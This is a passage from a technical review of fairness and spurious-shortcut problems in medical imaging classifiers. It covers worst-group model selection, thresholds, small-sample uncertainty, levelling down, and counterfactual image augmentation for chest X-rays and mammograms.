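Zong and colleagues compared three such rules using ERM alone. The first picked the model that performed best overall on validation images. The second excluded any model that could be improved for one group without harming another, then picked the remaining model with the highest worst-group AUC. The third picked the model closest to a hypothetical one with the best AUC achieved for each group.

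The worst-group rule ranked significantly better than the overall rule on worst-group AUC, with an average rank of about 1.5 compared with about 2.5. Its overall AUC was not significantly worse. Developers can therefore improve results for the worst group by changing how they choose a model, without changing how they train it. A study can also make group DRO appear better than ERM by choosing the group DRO model on its worst-group score and the ERM model on its average score.

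The worst-group rule needs enough validation images, but in the reproducibility study each small group had only two, except in Follicles. A classifier that is right half the time in such a group has a 25% chance of classifying both images correctly, so about five of 20 such classifiers would score 100% on that group. Follicles had more validation images, but the version of P-ClArC selected with the rule still had an average group accuracy of only 76.6% on new images. Changing one setting would have raised this to 81.1%, a larger difference than that between P-ClArC and group DRO.

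### Fixed thresholds

The AUC measures only how well a classifier ranks patients, but a hospital flags everyone whose score exceeds some threshold. Suppose a classifier gives every patient in one group a score 0.2 lower than it gives comparable patients in another group. This difference doesn't affect the AUC within either group, but at a shared threshold the classifier misses more of the sick patients in the first group. Studies that use AUC and studies that use miss rates can therefore reach different conclusions about the same classifier.

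Pham and colleagues isolated this effect. For most comparisons, they set the threshold for each finding to maximise the F1 score on validation images. They then lowered the thresholds for rare findings in the classifier with class-and-group weighting, leaving its scores unchanged. They chose the new thresholds to minimise the miss rate in the worst-off group, while requiring that at least 5% of the flagged validation images showed the finding.

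On VinDr-CXR, lowering the thresholds reduced the miss rate from 47.1% to 26.9%. On MIMIC-CXR, the miss rate fell from 85.9% to 77.3% for ERM and from 88.8% to 80.6% for group DRO, a smaller effect but still larger than that of any change in training. Lowering the thresholds only for ERM would make it look 11.5 points better than group DRO, while lowering them only for group DRO would make ERM look 5.3 points worse. At matching thresholds, ERM was about three points better.

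Lower thresholds also produce more false alarms. On VinDr-CXR, the number of rare findings flagged per 100 X-rays rose from 4.9 to 38.9, although only 3.7 per 100 were present, so at least nine in ten flags were wrong. When at least 10% of flags had to be correct, instead of 5%, there were 18.2 flags per 100 X-rays and a miss rate of 31.3%. On MIMIC-CXR, the same 10% requirement reduced the miss rate slightly, from 86.6% to 81.1%, and raised the number of flags only from 6.4 to 7.1.

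### How uncertain a small group's score is

Suppose a classifier is right on 40 of the 50 test images in a group. Its measured accuracy is 80%, and the usual approximate 95% interval is

0.80 ± 1.96 × √(0.80 × 0.20 / 50) = 0.80 ± 0.11

The true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 69% to 91%. Narrowing the interval to three points either side would take about 680 images.

Testing two classifiers on the same images makes the comparison more precise, but not always precise enough to tell which is better. For example, if ERM misclassifies 10 of 50 images, and group DRO corrects six of those errors but makes two new ones, accuracy rises from 80% to 88%. If the two methods were equally good, the eight images that only one of them classifies correctly would still split at least as unevenly as six to two 29% of the time.

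Worst-group accuracy also tends to be too low, because it is the lowest of several uncertain estimates. If a classifier is 80% accurate in each of eight groups, and each group has 50 test images, the lowest measured accuracy will average about 72%. Dividing patients into more groups lowers this figure further, even if the classifier is equally accurate for all of them. The group that scores worst may also change from one test sample to another, so a method that appears to improve accuracy for that group may only have been tested on a luckier sample.

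Many of the medical results rest on fewer than 50 images per group. On Follicles, four of the five correction methods had a worst-group accuracy of exactly 66.7%. The published scores are consistent with groups of about 25 test images, where one image changes accuracy by four percentage points, so the ranking of methods on that data set means little. The Camelyon17 test set is much larger, with 1,700 images per group, but the results could still depend on which eight training images were in each small group.

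VinDr-CXR has between three and 19 test patients for each rare finding. Most of the improvement from lower thresholds came from three findings with 46 patients in total. The classifier missed 32 of these patients before the change and four after it. Pham and colleagues repeated training three times on VinDr-CXR and found the same pattern, so it does not depend on a single training run. But the repeats used the same data, so they cannot show whether another 46 patients would have given the same result.

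Missing records add to the uncertainty. In the table of miss rates, the lower thresholds give 15.7% for the worst sex and 13.3% for the worst age group, both lower than the 26.9% for all patients. The worst group should not do better than the average. The likely explanation is that only 49% of the VinDr test images have a usable record of the patient's sex and only 31% a record of age, so many of the missed patients are not counted in any group.

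### Levelling down

Suppose one classifier has an AUC of 0.90 for men and 0.80 for women, and another has 0.78 for both. The second has no gap between the groups, but it is worse for both. Philosophers call this levelling down. Whether it counts as an improvement depends on what fairness is supposed to achieve.

Group fairness requires a classifier to perform equally well in all groups. Max–min fairness, which comes from the philosopher John Rawls, instead favours the classifier that performs best for its worst-served group. Group DRO follows max–min fairness because it minimises the highest group loss, not the gap between groups. Under this objective, worse performance in a well-served group is justified only if it improves performance in the worst-served group.

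Max–min fairness and group fairness often conflict in practice. *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers* found in 2022 that the methods that equalised performance did so by making it worse in every group. Zong and colleagues cite similar findings for large image networks outside medicine. They also observed that methods such as SWAD improved performance in all groups but sometimes widened the gap between them, which counts as progress under max–min fairness but not under group fairness.

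A summary score can favour levelling down without making it obvious. The equity-scaled score in *DuetMoE* divides the overall result by 1 plus the sum of each group's distance from it, whether the group is above or below. For group DRO on the prostate scans, this gives

0.607 / (1 + 0.126 + 0.061 + 0.064 + 0.087) = 0.454

If the score for T4 patients' outlines fell from 0.694 to the plain network's 0.656, the overall score would drop to 0.604, but the equity-scaled score would rise to 0.464 even though no patient had benefited.

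Zong and colleagues argue that the right fairness principle depends on what the classifier is used for. When it helps to allocate scarce resources such as intensive care beds, a gain for one group is a loss for another, and equal performance matters in itself. In diagnosis, making results worse for men does not help women, so developers should aim for the best possible performance on the worst-served group.

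This is persuasive for a classifier that gives a second opinion on each patient, but less clearly so for one that decides whose X-ray a radiologist reads first. The radiologist's time is limited, so many false alarms in one group make sick patients in another wait longer. If the classifier flags 38.9 of every 100 X-rays, even a threshold chosen to protect the worst-off group could delay the patients it was meant to help. Equalising miss rates by missing more patients in the better-served group would shorten the queue only because more sick people would be left out of it.

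## How counterfactual images are made and added to training data

ERM, resampling and group DRO use only the images a hospital already has, while counterfactual augmentation adds edited copies. In the running example, suppose a generative model makes one copy of each of the 1,000 X-rays. It removes the device if there is one and adds one if there is not, and each copy keeps the original diagnosis.

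| Group | Original images | Edited copies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sick, device | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| Sick, no device | 50 | 450 | 500 |
| Healthy, device | 50 | 450 | 500 |
| Healthy, no device | 450 | 50 | 500 |

The device rule is now right on only half the images. In the two-cue example, the device's log-odds fall from 2.20 to 0, so ordinary ERM learns the sign-only classifier, which is 85% accurate in every group. The copies can also provide images for a group that has none, which no weighting can do. Without the 100 images that contradict the device rule, flipping the device in the other 900 would still give 450 images per group. *To do(x) or not to do(x)* (2026) also adds one synthetic image per training image, but changes the patient's sex instead of the device.

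Flipping the device in every copy works better here than choosing at random whether each copy has one. Reddy, Bachu and colleagues (2023), in *On Counterfactual Data Augmentation Under Confounding*, use "confounder" in the strict sense of a common cause. They prove that the correlation disappears from the generated images if the generator sets either the artefact or the disease independently of their common causes. But developers usually add the copies to the original images, which still contain the correlation. With random choice, the combined data would have 700 images in each large group and 300 in each small one, and the device would still match the diagnosis in 70% of images.

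The arithmetic also assumes that the edits change only the device. Suppose that 20% of device removals also erase the effusion. Then 90 of the 450 copies added to "sick, no device" show no disease, so 18% of that group's 500 images are mislabelled. Even if effusion were otherwise a perfect sign of disease, 90 of the 590 images with neither effusion nor device would be labelled "sick", compared with none of the 500 images with a device but no effusion. The absence of a device would then weakly predict the label "sick", the reverse of the original shortcut.

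Traces of editing can also let a network keep relying on the device. If it can recognise edited images, it can work out whether the original had a device, because the edit always reverses the device status. The original status still matches the diagnosis in 1,800 of the 2,000 images (90%). On new, unedited X-rays, a network using this method would make the same predictions as the device rule. Passing the original images through the generator without editing them would make the traces less useful, because all the training images would then have them.

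### Abduction, action and prediction

A structural causal model has an equation for each variable, which calculates it from its direct causes and a noise term. The noise term stands for everything else that affects the variable in a particular case. In a simple model of the X-rays, heart failure affects whether a patient has an effusion and whether they have a pacemaker, and both affect the image. The image's noise term covers details such as rib shape, posture and exposure.

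Suppose the brightness of one pixel is 100 + 60 × device + u, where device is 1 or 0 and u is the noise. The pixel has a brightness of 175 in a patient with a pacemaker. A counterfactual without the pacemaker takes three steps:

1. Abduction infers what is particular to this image. Since 175 = 100 + 60 + u, the noise is 15.
2. Action changes the chosen variable, here by setting the device to 0.
3. Prediction recalculates the image with the same noise, giving 100 + 0 + 15 = 115.

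Without abduction, the generator would have to draw new noise and would produce an image of a different patient. The causal model also determines what else should change. Removing the pacemaker leaves the heart failure and effusion unchanged, because changing an effect does not change its cause. Removing the heart failure could change both the pacemaker and the effusion.

Modelling real images requires a neural network instead of a one-line equation. *High Fidelity Image Counterfactuals with Probabilistic Causal Models* (2023) uses an encoder to infer a set of numbers that serve as the image's noise, and a decoder to combine these numbers with the changed attributes to produce the new image. The developer has to supply the causal links, and incorrect links lead to incorrect edits.

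Counterfactual images do not help if the generator is poor, even if the causal argument for using them is correct. Reddy and colleagues tested several generators on three sets of handwritten digits in which features such as colour were correlated with the digit. Adding images from a diffusion model raised accuracy on unbiased test data by 11 to 24 percentage points over ERM. A conditional GAN, an older type of generator, was meant to make the same change, but adding its images lowered accuracy on all three sets, in one case from 41.8% to 17.5%. The generators learned from the small part of the training data without the correlation, and a generator for X-rays would probably need many more such examples than one for digits.

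### Editing an X-ray by changing its caption

Kumar, Kriz and colleagues (2025), in *PRISM*, edit chest X-rays using written descriptions. The method adapts Stable Diffusion, a public image generator trained on everyday pictures and their captions:

1. Turn each image's labels into a caption, such as "chest x-ray of a patient showing pleural effusion, cardiomegaly". (Cardiomegaly is an enlarged heart.)
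2. Fine-tune the part of Stable Diffusion that removes noise, using CheXpert images and these captions. Leave the text encoder and the image compressor unchanged.
3. Convert the X-ray to be edited into noise with a deterministic procedure called DDIM. Because the procedure adds no randomness, running it backwards with the same caption approximately restores the X-ray.
4. Run it backwards with an edited caption, for example one that describes a patient without medical devices.
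5. Discard the result if the change in the image does not match the change in the caption.

The last step uses encoders that represent images and text as lists of numbers. If ΔX is the change in the image's numbers and ΔT the change in the caption's, the score is

S = (ΔX · ΔT) / (‖ΔX‖ ‖ΔT‖)

A score of 1 means both changed in the same direction, and 0 means the changes are unrelated. The filter drops edits that score below 0.1. It can catch an edit that changed nothing relevant, but an edit that removes both the pacemaker and the effusion might still pass.

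These steps resemble the causal method, with DDIM inversion as abduction, the new caption as action and the final image as prediction. *Leveraging Vision Language Foundation Models to Reveal Hidden Image Attribute Relationships* (Kumar, 2025) uses the same three steps to explain how such models generate counterfactuals. But a caption does not specify which attributes cause which, so what the generator keeps the same depends on what it learned from its training data. *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (Xing, Rasal and colleagues, 2026) adapts this kind of general image model to causal editing.

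The PRISM team then added edited images to the training data of an existing classifier and retrained it.

| Accuracy on held-out images | Original classifier | Retrained with PRISM images |
|---|---|---|
| Pleural effusion | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Cardiomegaly | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| No finding | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Support devices | 0.86 | 0.88 |

The substantial improvement for effusion does not establish that the classifier stopped relying on devices. All the figures come from one held-out test set, in which devices and effusion presumably occur together as they do in the training data. Kumar and colleagues leave out-of-distribution testing to future work and give no results by group, so the gain could have come entirely from patients with the usual pairing. The comparison also lacks a control trained with the same number of other synthetic images, so the gain might simply reflect a larger training set.

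### Edits guided by a biased classifier

Many earlier methods, including the CycleGAN in the McGill study, use a classifier to guide the generator, so the edits follow whatever shortcut the classifier has learned. Kumar and colleagues reported in 2023 that the generator, when guided by the ERM classifier, enlarged the black dot in a healthy patient's image when producing a sick version.

That behaviour is useful for explaining a classifier but harmful in training data. Suppose a developer requests healthy versions of the 450 images of sick patients with a device, and the generator erases the devices but leaves the fluid. This adds 450 images to the training data that are labelled "healthy" but show fluid and no device. Retraining on these images would strengthen the shortcut, because the device rule is now right on 1,350 of 1,450 images (93%), while a perfect fluid detector is right on only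 1,000 (69%).

Developers can guide the generator with a classifier trained by group DRO, or add guidance from an artefact detector, as Fathi and colleagues did to preserve devices. Both options require labels for the artefact. PRISM edits images without a classifier, but its captions come from data in which effusion and devices often occur together, so the generator could learn to associate the word "effusion" with devices as well as fluid.

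### Confining the edit to one structure

*Segmentor-guided Counterfactual Fine-Tuning for Locally Coherent and Targeted Image Synthesis* (Xia, Sinclair and colleagues, 2025) uses a segmentation model to keep edits local when changing the size of a lung or heart on a chest X-ray. Earlier methods fine-tuned the generator with a regressor, a network that estimates the size directly from the image. The regressor may use features that merely accompany a large lung, such as overall brightness, and the generator can then produce the target size estimate by changing those features.

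In the newer method, the segmentation model estimates the probability that each pixel of the edited image belongs to the lung. The sum of these probabilities is the lung's area, and training adjusts the generator's weights to bring that area closer to the requested one. To increase the area, the generator has to produce more pixels that look like lung. The segmentation model is needed only while the generator is being trained.

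The table gives the average percentage error on PadChest when the generator changed one structure, as measured by a separately trained segmentation model.

| Structure changed | No fine-tuning | Regressor | Segmentation model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left lung | 16.1 | 13.4 | 10.0 |
| Right lung | 16.9 | 13.3 | 10.1 |
| Heart | 14.2 | 11.8 | 8.5 |

On these X-rays, the two fine-tuned generators had similar errors for the structures that were supposed to stay the same. They differed more clearly on coronary artery scans. When the generator changed the amount of soft plaque, the error in the area of the artery's open channel was 12.6 mm² after fine-tuning with the regressor and 6.3 mm² with the segmentation model. Without fine-tuning it was 5.8 mm², so using the segmentation model limited the side effects of fine-tuning but did not remove them.

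Total area does not specify where along an artery the plaque should grow. In *Positional Segmentor-Guided Counterfactual Fine-Tuning for Spatially Localized Image Synthesis*, Xia, Sinclair and colleagues (2026) therefore divided the artery into three regions and set a target area for each. The benefit varied greatly. For the open channel in the region farthest from the heart, the error fell from 66.8 with a regressor to 19.4, but for calcified plaque in the region nearest the heart, it fell only from 7.89 to 7.77. Neither study trained a disease classifier on the edited images, so neither tested whether adding them to training data improves classification.

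### Erasing lesions from mammograms

Inpainting limits an edit more strictly, because the generator can redraw only the area inside a mask. Garcia, Mourão and colleagues (2026), in *Healthy Counterfactual Generation via Diffusion Inpainting for Mammography Classification*, trained a diffusion model on healthy mammograms and used it to replace lesions with normal-looking tissue. Radiologists had already marked the lesions with boxes. At each denoising step, the method combines two images:

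new image = M × original with added noise + (1 − M) × generated image

M is 1 outside the box and 0 inside it, so the model changes only the box, using the surrounding breast as a guide. The team made 1,410 healthy copies, which enlarged the healthy class in the training data by 13%, and trained four types of classifier with and without them. To compare sensitivity, the team set each classifier's threshold so that it correctly classified 80% of the healthy images.

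| Classifier | Sensitivity at 80% specificity, original | With copies | AUC, original | With copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | 65.9% | 66.5% | 0.803 | 0.802 |
| ViT | 63.7% | 65.0% | 0.778 | 0.784 |
| Mammo-CLIP | 73.7% | 74.7% | 0.846 | 0.848 |
| FPN-MIL | 73.2% | 74.5% | 0.841 | 0.840 |

All four classifiers gained between 0.6 and 1.3 percentage points, while the AUC barely changed. Garcia and colleagues also report a larger sensitivity gain of 4.6 points for ConvNeXt when specificity was not fixed, but its specificity fell by 4.4 points, so most of that gain comes from a change of threshold. Specificity fell in three of the four classifiers in this comparison. The paper does not report variation between training runs, so the smaller gains could be due to chance.

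Each copy shows the same breast as the abnormal image it was made from, so a classifier cannot tell the two apart by the surrounding tissue. But because every inpainted image is labelled healthy, the classifier could learn to use traces of inpainting as a sign of health and label the copies correctly without learning anything about lesions. Inpainting random areas of other images, both healthy and abnormal, would remove this clue.

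Erasing disease also weakens the correlation less than flipping the artefact does. If a generator made a healthy copy of each of the 500 sick patients' images in the running example, both healthy groups would grow to 500 images, but "sick, no device" would still have 50. Among images with a device, 47% would be sick, compared with 9% of those without one. To remove the correlation completely, the developer would also have to add disease to healthy images. Garcia and colleagues avoided this because lesions are scarce and vary so much.

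### Attribute amplification

An edit can also exaggerate attributes that it should leave alone. Xia, Roschewitz and colleagues found this problem in causal models trained on MIMIC-CXR (*Mitigating attribute amplification in counterfactual image generation*, 2024). The generator often failed to make requested changes, so earlier researchers had fine-tuned it until separate classifiers recognised every attribute in the edited image, including the unchanged ones.

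Suppose the classifier gives a patient's mild effusion a probability of 0.65, and the generator is meant to change only the patient's recorded race. The training label for effusion is still 1, so fine-tuning rewards the generator for raising the 0.65 towards 1 by making the effusion more obvious. The study replaces this hard label with a soft one, the classifier's prediction for the original image. Fine-tuning then favours an edited image that also scores 0.65. Attributes that are meant to change keep their hard labels.

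The effusion classifier had an AUC of 0.942 on real images. On images edited to change the patient's sex, its AUC rose to 0.978 with hard labels, although the edits should not have made effusions easier to recognise. With soft labels, it was 0.945.

Xia and colleagues also trained new classifiers entirely on edited images and tested them on real ones. These are the AUCs:

| Training images | Recognising sex | Recognising effusion |
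|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.996 | 0.942 |
| Sex edited, hard labels | 0.796 | 0.898 |
| Sex edited, soft labels | 0.900 | 0.940 |
| Effusion edited, no fine-tuning | 0.981 | 0.304 |
| Effusion edited, hard labels | 0.952 | 0.888 |
| Effusion edited, soft labels | 0.995 | 0.900 |

The score of 0.304 is worse than chance, presumably because the generator often left the original disease visible while the label changed. Soft labels brought results closer to those from training on real images in every comparison shown, but a gap remained for edited effusions. In augmentation, exaggerated disease could be a particular problem for sick patients without a device if their real effusions tend to be small, because the classifier would have trained on more obvious ones.

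Diffusion models can amplify attributes even without such fine-tuning. They often use a guidance weight, ω, to make an edit more noticeable. At each step, the model predicts the noise once with the requested attributes (ε₁) and once without them (ε₀), and uses

ε = ε₀ + ω × (ε₁ − ε₀)

When the guidance weight ω is above 1, the model exaggerates the effect of all the listed attributes, including those that should stay the same. *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance* (Xia, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) found that changing breast density in mammograms could add circular skin markers to the image as an artefact.

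To fix this, they use one guidance weight for the attributes that should change and another for the rest. When they changed sex on MIMIC-CXR images, the unintended change in AUC fell from 10.7 points with ordinary guidance to 0.6. The method cannot protect unrecorded attributes, such as skin markers that nobody has labelled, because it cannot assign them a separate weight.

### Checking the edited images

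Researchers cannot compare an edited X-ray with the patient's true counterfactual, so they check properties that a correct edit must have. *Measuring axiomatic soundness of counterfactual image models* (2023) proposed measures of three such properties: composition, effectiveness and reversibility. The table also includes unchanged attributes, which are checked separately in the work on amplification.

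| Property | Test | What can go unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| Identity preserved (composition) | Request no change and compare the result with the original | The generator ignores every request |
| Target changed (effectiveness) | Run a separate classifier for the requested attribute | The change is exaggerated, or the classifier uses a shortcut |
| Other attributes unchanged | Compare other classifiers' predictions before and after the edit | An unrecorded attribute changes |
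| Original recovered (reversibility) | Undo the edit and compare the result with the original | The generator ignores every request |

If F(x, a, b) is the result of changing image x from attributes a to attributes b, *Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction* (2025) measures composition and reversibility as

composition error = L₁(x, F(x, a, a))

reversibility error = L₁(x, F(F(x, a, b), b, a))

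where L₁ is the pixel difference between two images. A generator that always returns the original has an error of 0 on both, as *Counterfactual Generative Modeling with Variational Causal Inference* (2024) points out, so these tests are useful only alongside effectiveness. Repeating the same edit many times can reveal small distortions. *Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport* (2025) also suggests checking that several changes give the same result whether the generator makes them together or one at a time.

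In the running example, it is most important that removing a device leaves the effusion unchanged, but this is also the hardest property to check. An effusion classifier that relies on devices predicts a lower probability of effusion when the device is removed, even if the fluid remains. Using it to screen edits would therefore exclude correct edits as well as bad ones. A classifier trained on balanced groups would be more reliable, but a developer who already had enough images to train one might not need the augmentation.

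Radiologists can inspect the images instead. In the mammography study, one radiologist rated 70 edited and 30 real healthy images without knowing which were which, and gave the edited ones slightly lower scores for realism. Six others reviewed a further set and rated the edits lower when the erased area was larger. For device removal, a radiologist would need to check whether each edited X-ray still shows the effusion. If all 50 X-rays in a random sample still showed it, the true failure rate would probably be below 6%. At 6%, 27 of the 500 images labelled "sick, no device" would have the wrong label, instead of 90.

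## What counterfactual augmentation does for rare, absent and external groups

An edited X-ray can pass every check on the image without improving the classifier trained on it. To measure its effect, researchers have to retrain the classifier and test it on real patients in whom the usual pairing of disease and misleading feature no longer holds. *To do(x) or not to do(x)*, which a University of Oxford team completed in September 2026, does this for effusion on CheXpert, with the patient's sex as the misleading feature.

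The team set the bias level b by choosing training images so that a fraction b of the men were healthy and the same fraction of the women had an effusion. At b = 0.5, sex gives no information about the diagnosis. At b = 0.95, only 5% of the men have an effusion and only 5% of the women do not. The test images kept their original mix, without the artificial correlation.

A generator trained on the same biased images then made one synthetic image for each real one, with the proportions reversed, so that the combined data were balanced. In some runs, the synthetic images were edited copies of real X-rays. An edit can create the rare pairing by changing either the sex or the disease, and the study describes changes to the disease when explaining its age results. In other runs, the generator made new images from random numbers, so they did not correspond to any real patient.

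The study also varied how the generator treats related variables. It assumes that age affects the risk of effusion, and that age and effusion both affect lung volume. When an edit removes an effusion, the generator can do one of three things:

- Deterministic: keep the recorded age and lung volume.
- Undirected: re-estimate both from their statistical association with effusion.
- Causal: re-estimate lung volume, which is an effect of effusion, but keep age, which is a cause.

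### Rare groups with full labels

These are the AUCs, multiplied by 100 and averaged over three runs, when every training image had its labels.

| Bias | No added images | Edited, deterministic | Edited, undirected | Edited, causal | Sampled, deterministic | Sampled, undirected | Sampled, causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 91.4 | 91.2 | 91.9 | 91.6 | 92.0 | 91.0 | 91.8 |
| 0.8 | 86.4 | 88.0 | 87.2 | 87.6 | 87.8 | 87.4 | 87.3 |
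| 0.9 | 85.1 | 84.3 | 86.7 | 85.0 | 85.1 | 85.2 | 83.5 |
| 0.95 | 81.8 | 82.6 | 84.0 | 84.3 | 82.2 | 83.6 | 83.1 |
| 1 | 50.3 | about 52.6 | about 51.3 | 52.7 | 51.5 | 51.1 | 51.8 |

(The two approximate values follow from the study's column averages.)

At a bias of 0.95, all six kinds of synthetic image helped, and causal edits helped most, raising the AUC from 81.8 to 84.3. The bias had lowered the AUC by 9.6 points compared with unbiased training data, so the edits restored only about a quarter of the loss, even though the added images should have removed the correlation completely. Some edits may have failed, or the classifier may have learned to tell synthetic images from real ones and kept using sex to classify the real ones.

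The study states that synthetic images improved performance at every bias level and label share. But at a bias of 0.9, three of the six variants scored below the unaugmented classifier's 85.1. Overall, augmentation lowered the AUC in seven of 126 comparisons, five of them with full labels. Most of the drops and many of the gains are small, and the study does not report how much results varied across the three runs. It also gives one AUC for all test patients, not separate figures for groups such as men with an effusion or women without one. A higher AUC on unbiased data suggests that the classifier relies less on sex, but it does not measure performance on the worst group.

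### Rare groups with few labels

The team repeated the experiment after hiding the recorded variables for most of the images, and the generator predicted the missing values itself. The AUCs below are averages over the four bias levels from 0.5 to 0.95.

| Images with labels | No added images | Edited, deterministic | Edited, causal | Sampled, deterministic | Sampled, causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
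| 100% | 86.2 | 86.5 | 87.1 | 86.8 | 86.4 |
| 20% | 81.7 | 82.8 | 85.0 | 83.1 | 85.6 |
| 10% | 80.4 | 81.2 | 84.0 | 81.9 | 83.9 |
| 5% | 78.0 | 78.6 | 80.4 | 79.9 | 82.4 |
| 1% | 75.4 | 76.7 | 79.1 | 79.1 | 81.0 |

Causal edits did slightly better than sampled images when all the labels were available, but worse with 5% or fewer. The study attributes this to a trade-off between realism and variety. Edited images tend to look more realistic because they start from real X-rays, but when few patients are labelled, all the edits are copies of those few. The sampled images were more varied, especially when labels were scarce, as measured by their spread in a network's representation.

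The generators that used links between variables also outperformed the deterministic one as labels became scarcer, presumably because age and lung volume helped them fill in missing diagnoses.

These larger gains are little evidence that the classifier relies less on shortcuts, though. With 1% of the labels and no bias, causal sampling raised the AUC from 78.3 to 87.2. At a bias of 0.95, the AUC rose only from 72.8 to 76.2. Most of the benefit in this setting must therefore come from something other than breaking the correlation, probably the extra labelled examples. A hospital with few labels may still want that benefit, but it could not conclude from the higher AUC that its classifier had stopped using the patient's sex.

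### Groups with no images at all

At a bias of 1, every man in the training data is healthy and every woman has an effusion. The unaugmented classifier had an AUC of 50.3, which is what a rule based on sex alone would score when sex and effusion are unrelated. Adding generated images raised the AUC to between 51 and 53. Neither reweighting the existing images nor generating new ones could supply the two missing groups, men with an effusion and healthy women.

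A version of the earlier one-pixel model shows why. Suppose a pixel's brightness is

100 + a × female + b × effusion + noise

where female and effusion are each 1 or 0. In this training set the two always have the same value. If the pixel averages 160 in the women and 100 in the men, the generator can work out that a + b = 60, but a = 60 with b = 0 fits the data exactly as well as a = 0 with b = 60. The first solution gives a healthy woman a brightness of 160 and the second gives her 100. More images of the same kind would not settle the matter. Nor would the causal graph, because it specifies which variables affect the image but not what each of them looks like.

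The generator needs evidence from outside the biased data. In the example, X-rays of healthy women from another collection would determine the value of a, provided the other hospital's scanner did not also change the brightness. A mask drawn around the fluid, or a segmentation model trained elsewhere, could also mark which part of the image belongs to the disease.

The Oxford experiment did not test the easier case in which only one group is empty. If the data in the running example lack only sick patients without a device, they still include healthy patients with and without one. A generator can learn from these healthy patients what a pacemaker looks like and then erase pacemakers from the images of sick patients. This works only if devices look much the same in healthy and sick patients, which may not be true of a chest drain half hidden by fluid.

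Pretraining on a larger collection is the most practical source of outside evidence. Xing and colleagues pretrained a generator, RadCF, on 223,414 CheXpert images and then adapted it to a second collection. They tested whether it could change an image's view, which is the direction the X-ray beam travels through the patient. The beam passes from back to front (PA) in most patients who can stand and from front to back (AP) in those who cannot. When adapted on 5% of the NIH collection, RadCF changed the view successfully in 99.3% of images, compared with 68.4% for a generator trained from scratch on the same 5%.

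RadCF also learned to add and remove medical devices in BRAX, a Brazilian dataset, although it was pretrained without device labels. As measured by separate classifiers, 73% of these edits changed the device as requested and 77% left the effusion status unchanged. Some of the apparent failures may be classifier errors, since the device detector for PA images had an AUC of only 0.74. Even so, these rates are too low to trust the edited images without checking them. The experiment also had images for every combination of device and disease, so it did not test groups that are absent from the data.

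### Flipping the view with RadCF

Xing and colleagues then used RadCF against a shortcut they had created in NIH images by choosing training images so that effusions appeared mostly in PA views. At the strongest bias, the data contained 5,053 healthy and 31 sick patients in AP view, and 156 healthy and 664 sick patients in PA view.

To detect the shortcut, the researchers flipped the view of each test image and counted how often the classifier's yes-or-no answer changed. This rate rose from 11% to 47% across ten bias levels. Ordinary image changes, such as small rotations and colour shifts, did not produce this rise. The AUC on real images stayed between 0.72 and 0.84, and they concluded that standard metrics miss the problem.

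That conclusion is too strong. On the most biased data, classifying by view alone would give an AUC of 0.96. The classifier's much lower score suggests that its test images were less biased than its training images. If so, the falling AUC was a warning.

For the repair, the team added view-flipped copies to the training data and compared the result with ordinary training, with simple distortions and with upsampling of the small groups. All three remedies used the same number of images. These are the results at the strongest bias:

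| Training data | AUC, real images | AUC, view-flipped images | Answers that change with the view | AUC gap between views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased images only | 0.703 | 0.531 | 59% | 0.084 |
| With upsampling | 0.734 | 0.581 | 47% | 0.030 |
| With simple distortions | 0.714 | 0.528 | 66% | 0.036 |
| With view-flipped copies | 0.712 | 0.683 | 12% | 0.071 |

The flipped copies made the classifier far less sensitive to the view, at least as RadCF renders it. They barely changed its performance on real images, where upsampling did better on both measures. The differences in real-image AUC are within the variation between the five test splits, so no method was clearly best.

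This mismatch has several possible explanations. A classifier that gives every patient the same answer would have a change rate of zero, so a low change rate does not guarantee good diagnoses. The edits may also have damaged the disease signs. When RadCF changed the view in a separate test, an effusion classifier's output matched the original diagnosis in only 73% of images. Finally, the team made the training copies with one version of RadCF and audited the classifier with another, to keep the classifier from merely learning one generator's quirks. But the two versions appear to share their pretraining, so they may share some of those quirks.

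The comparison also favoured augmentation because the generator had learned from the NIH collection, apparently without the artificial bias. Its training data therefore included many more sick patients in AP view than the classifier's did. In the Oxford experiment, both learned from the same biased images.

### Results at another hospital

The Oxford team also trained classifiers on biased CheXpert images, of which 10% were labelled, and tested the classifiers on MIMIC-CXR. The sex gap is the difference in performance between the two sexes, and the age gap is the difference in AUC between the best and worst of five age groups.

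| Added images | AUC | Sex gap | Age gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.873 | 0.021 | 0.087 |
| Edited, deterministic | 0.891 | 0.020 | 0.062 |
| Edited, undirected | 0.894 | 0.020 | 0.077 |
| Edited, causal | 0.897 | 0.019 | 0.067 |
| Sampled, deterministic | 0.892 | 0.019 | 0.055 |
| Sampled, undirected | 0.890 | 0.019 | 0.070 |
| Sampled, causal | 0.892 | 0.020 | 0.052 |

Every kind of synthetic image raised the AUC, by up to 2.4 points. The gap between the sexes hardly changed, although the augmentation was designed to neutralise sex. The gap was small to begin with, so there was little to gain. Without augmentation, the AUC was higher on MIMIC-CXR than at any bias level on CheXpert with the same share of labels (75.5 to 85.7 on the earlier scale). This external test was therefore not particularly hard, and it cannot show how well augmentation works when performance drops sharply at a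 new site.

The age gap narrowed more, even though nobody had tried to balance age. Undirected generation narrowed it least, because it changes age along with disease. In a separate check of the edits, adding or removing an effusion changed the patient's apparent age by an average of 9.7 years with the undirected generator, 3.8 with the causal one and 3.5 with the deterministic one. The undirected generator's healthy copies look younger and its sick copies older, so the added images weaken the link between sex and effusion but strengthen the link between age and effusion. The practical result is the same as that of the attribute amplification described earlier, but the cause is how the generator selects its inputs.

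A causal generator avoids this only if its graph is right. The team showed this on coloured handwritten digits, where they knew the true causes. When they reversed the arrows in the graph, the generator did only as well as the worse of the other two methods for each kind of edit. A developer who is unsure which way the arrows point can hold the other variables fixed, which worked almost as well as the causal method on MIMIC-CXR.

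### Pairing images across scanners

Edited images can also teach a network which differences to ignore before it sees any diagnoses. Roschewitz, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *Robust image representations with counterfactual contrastive learning*, applied this idea to scanners. Contrastive learning trains a network to give similar representations to two versions of the same image and different ones to unrelated images. For a matching pair i and j, the loss in SimCLR, a widely used method, is

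−ln [exp(s_ij/τ) / sum over all other images k of exp(s_ik/τ)]

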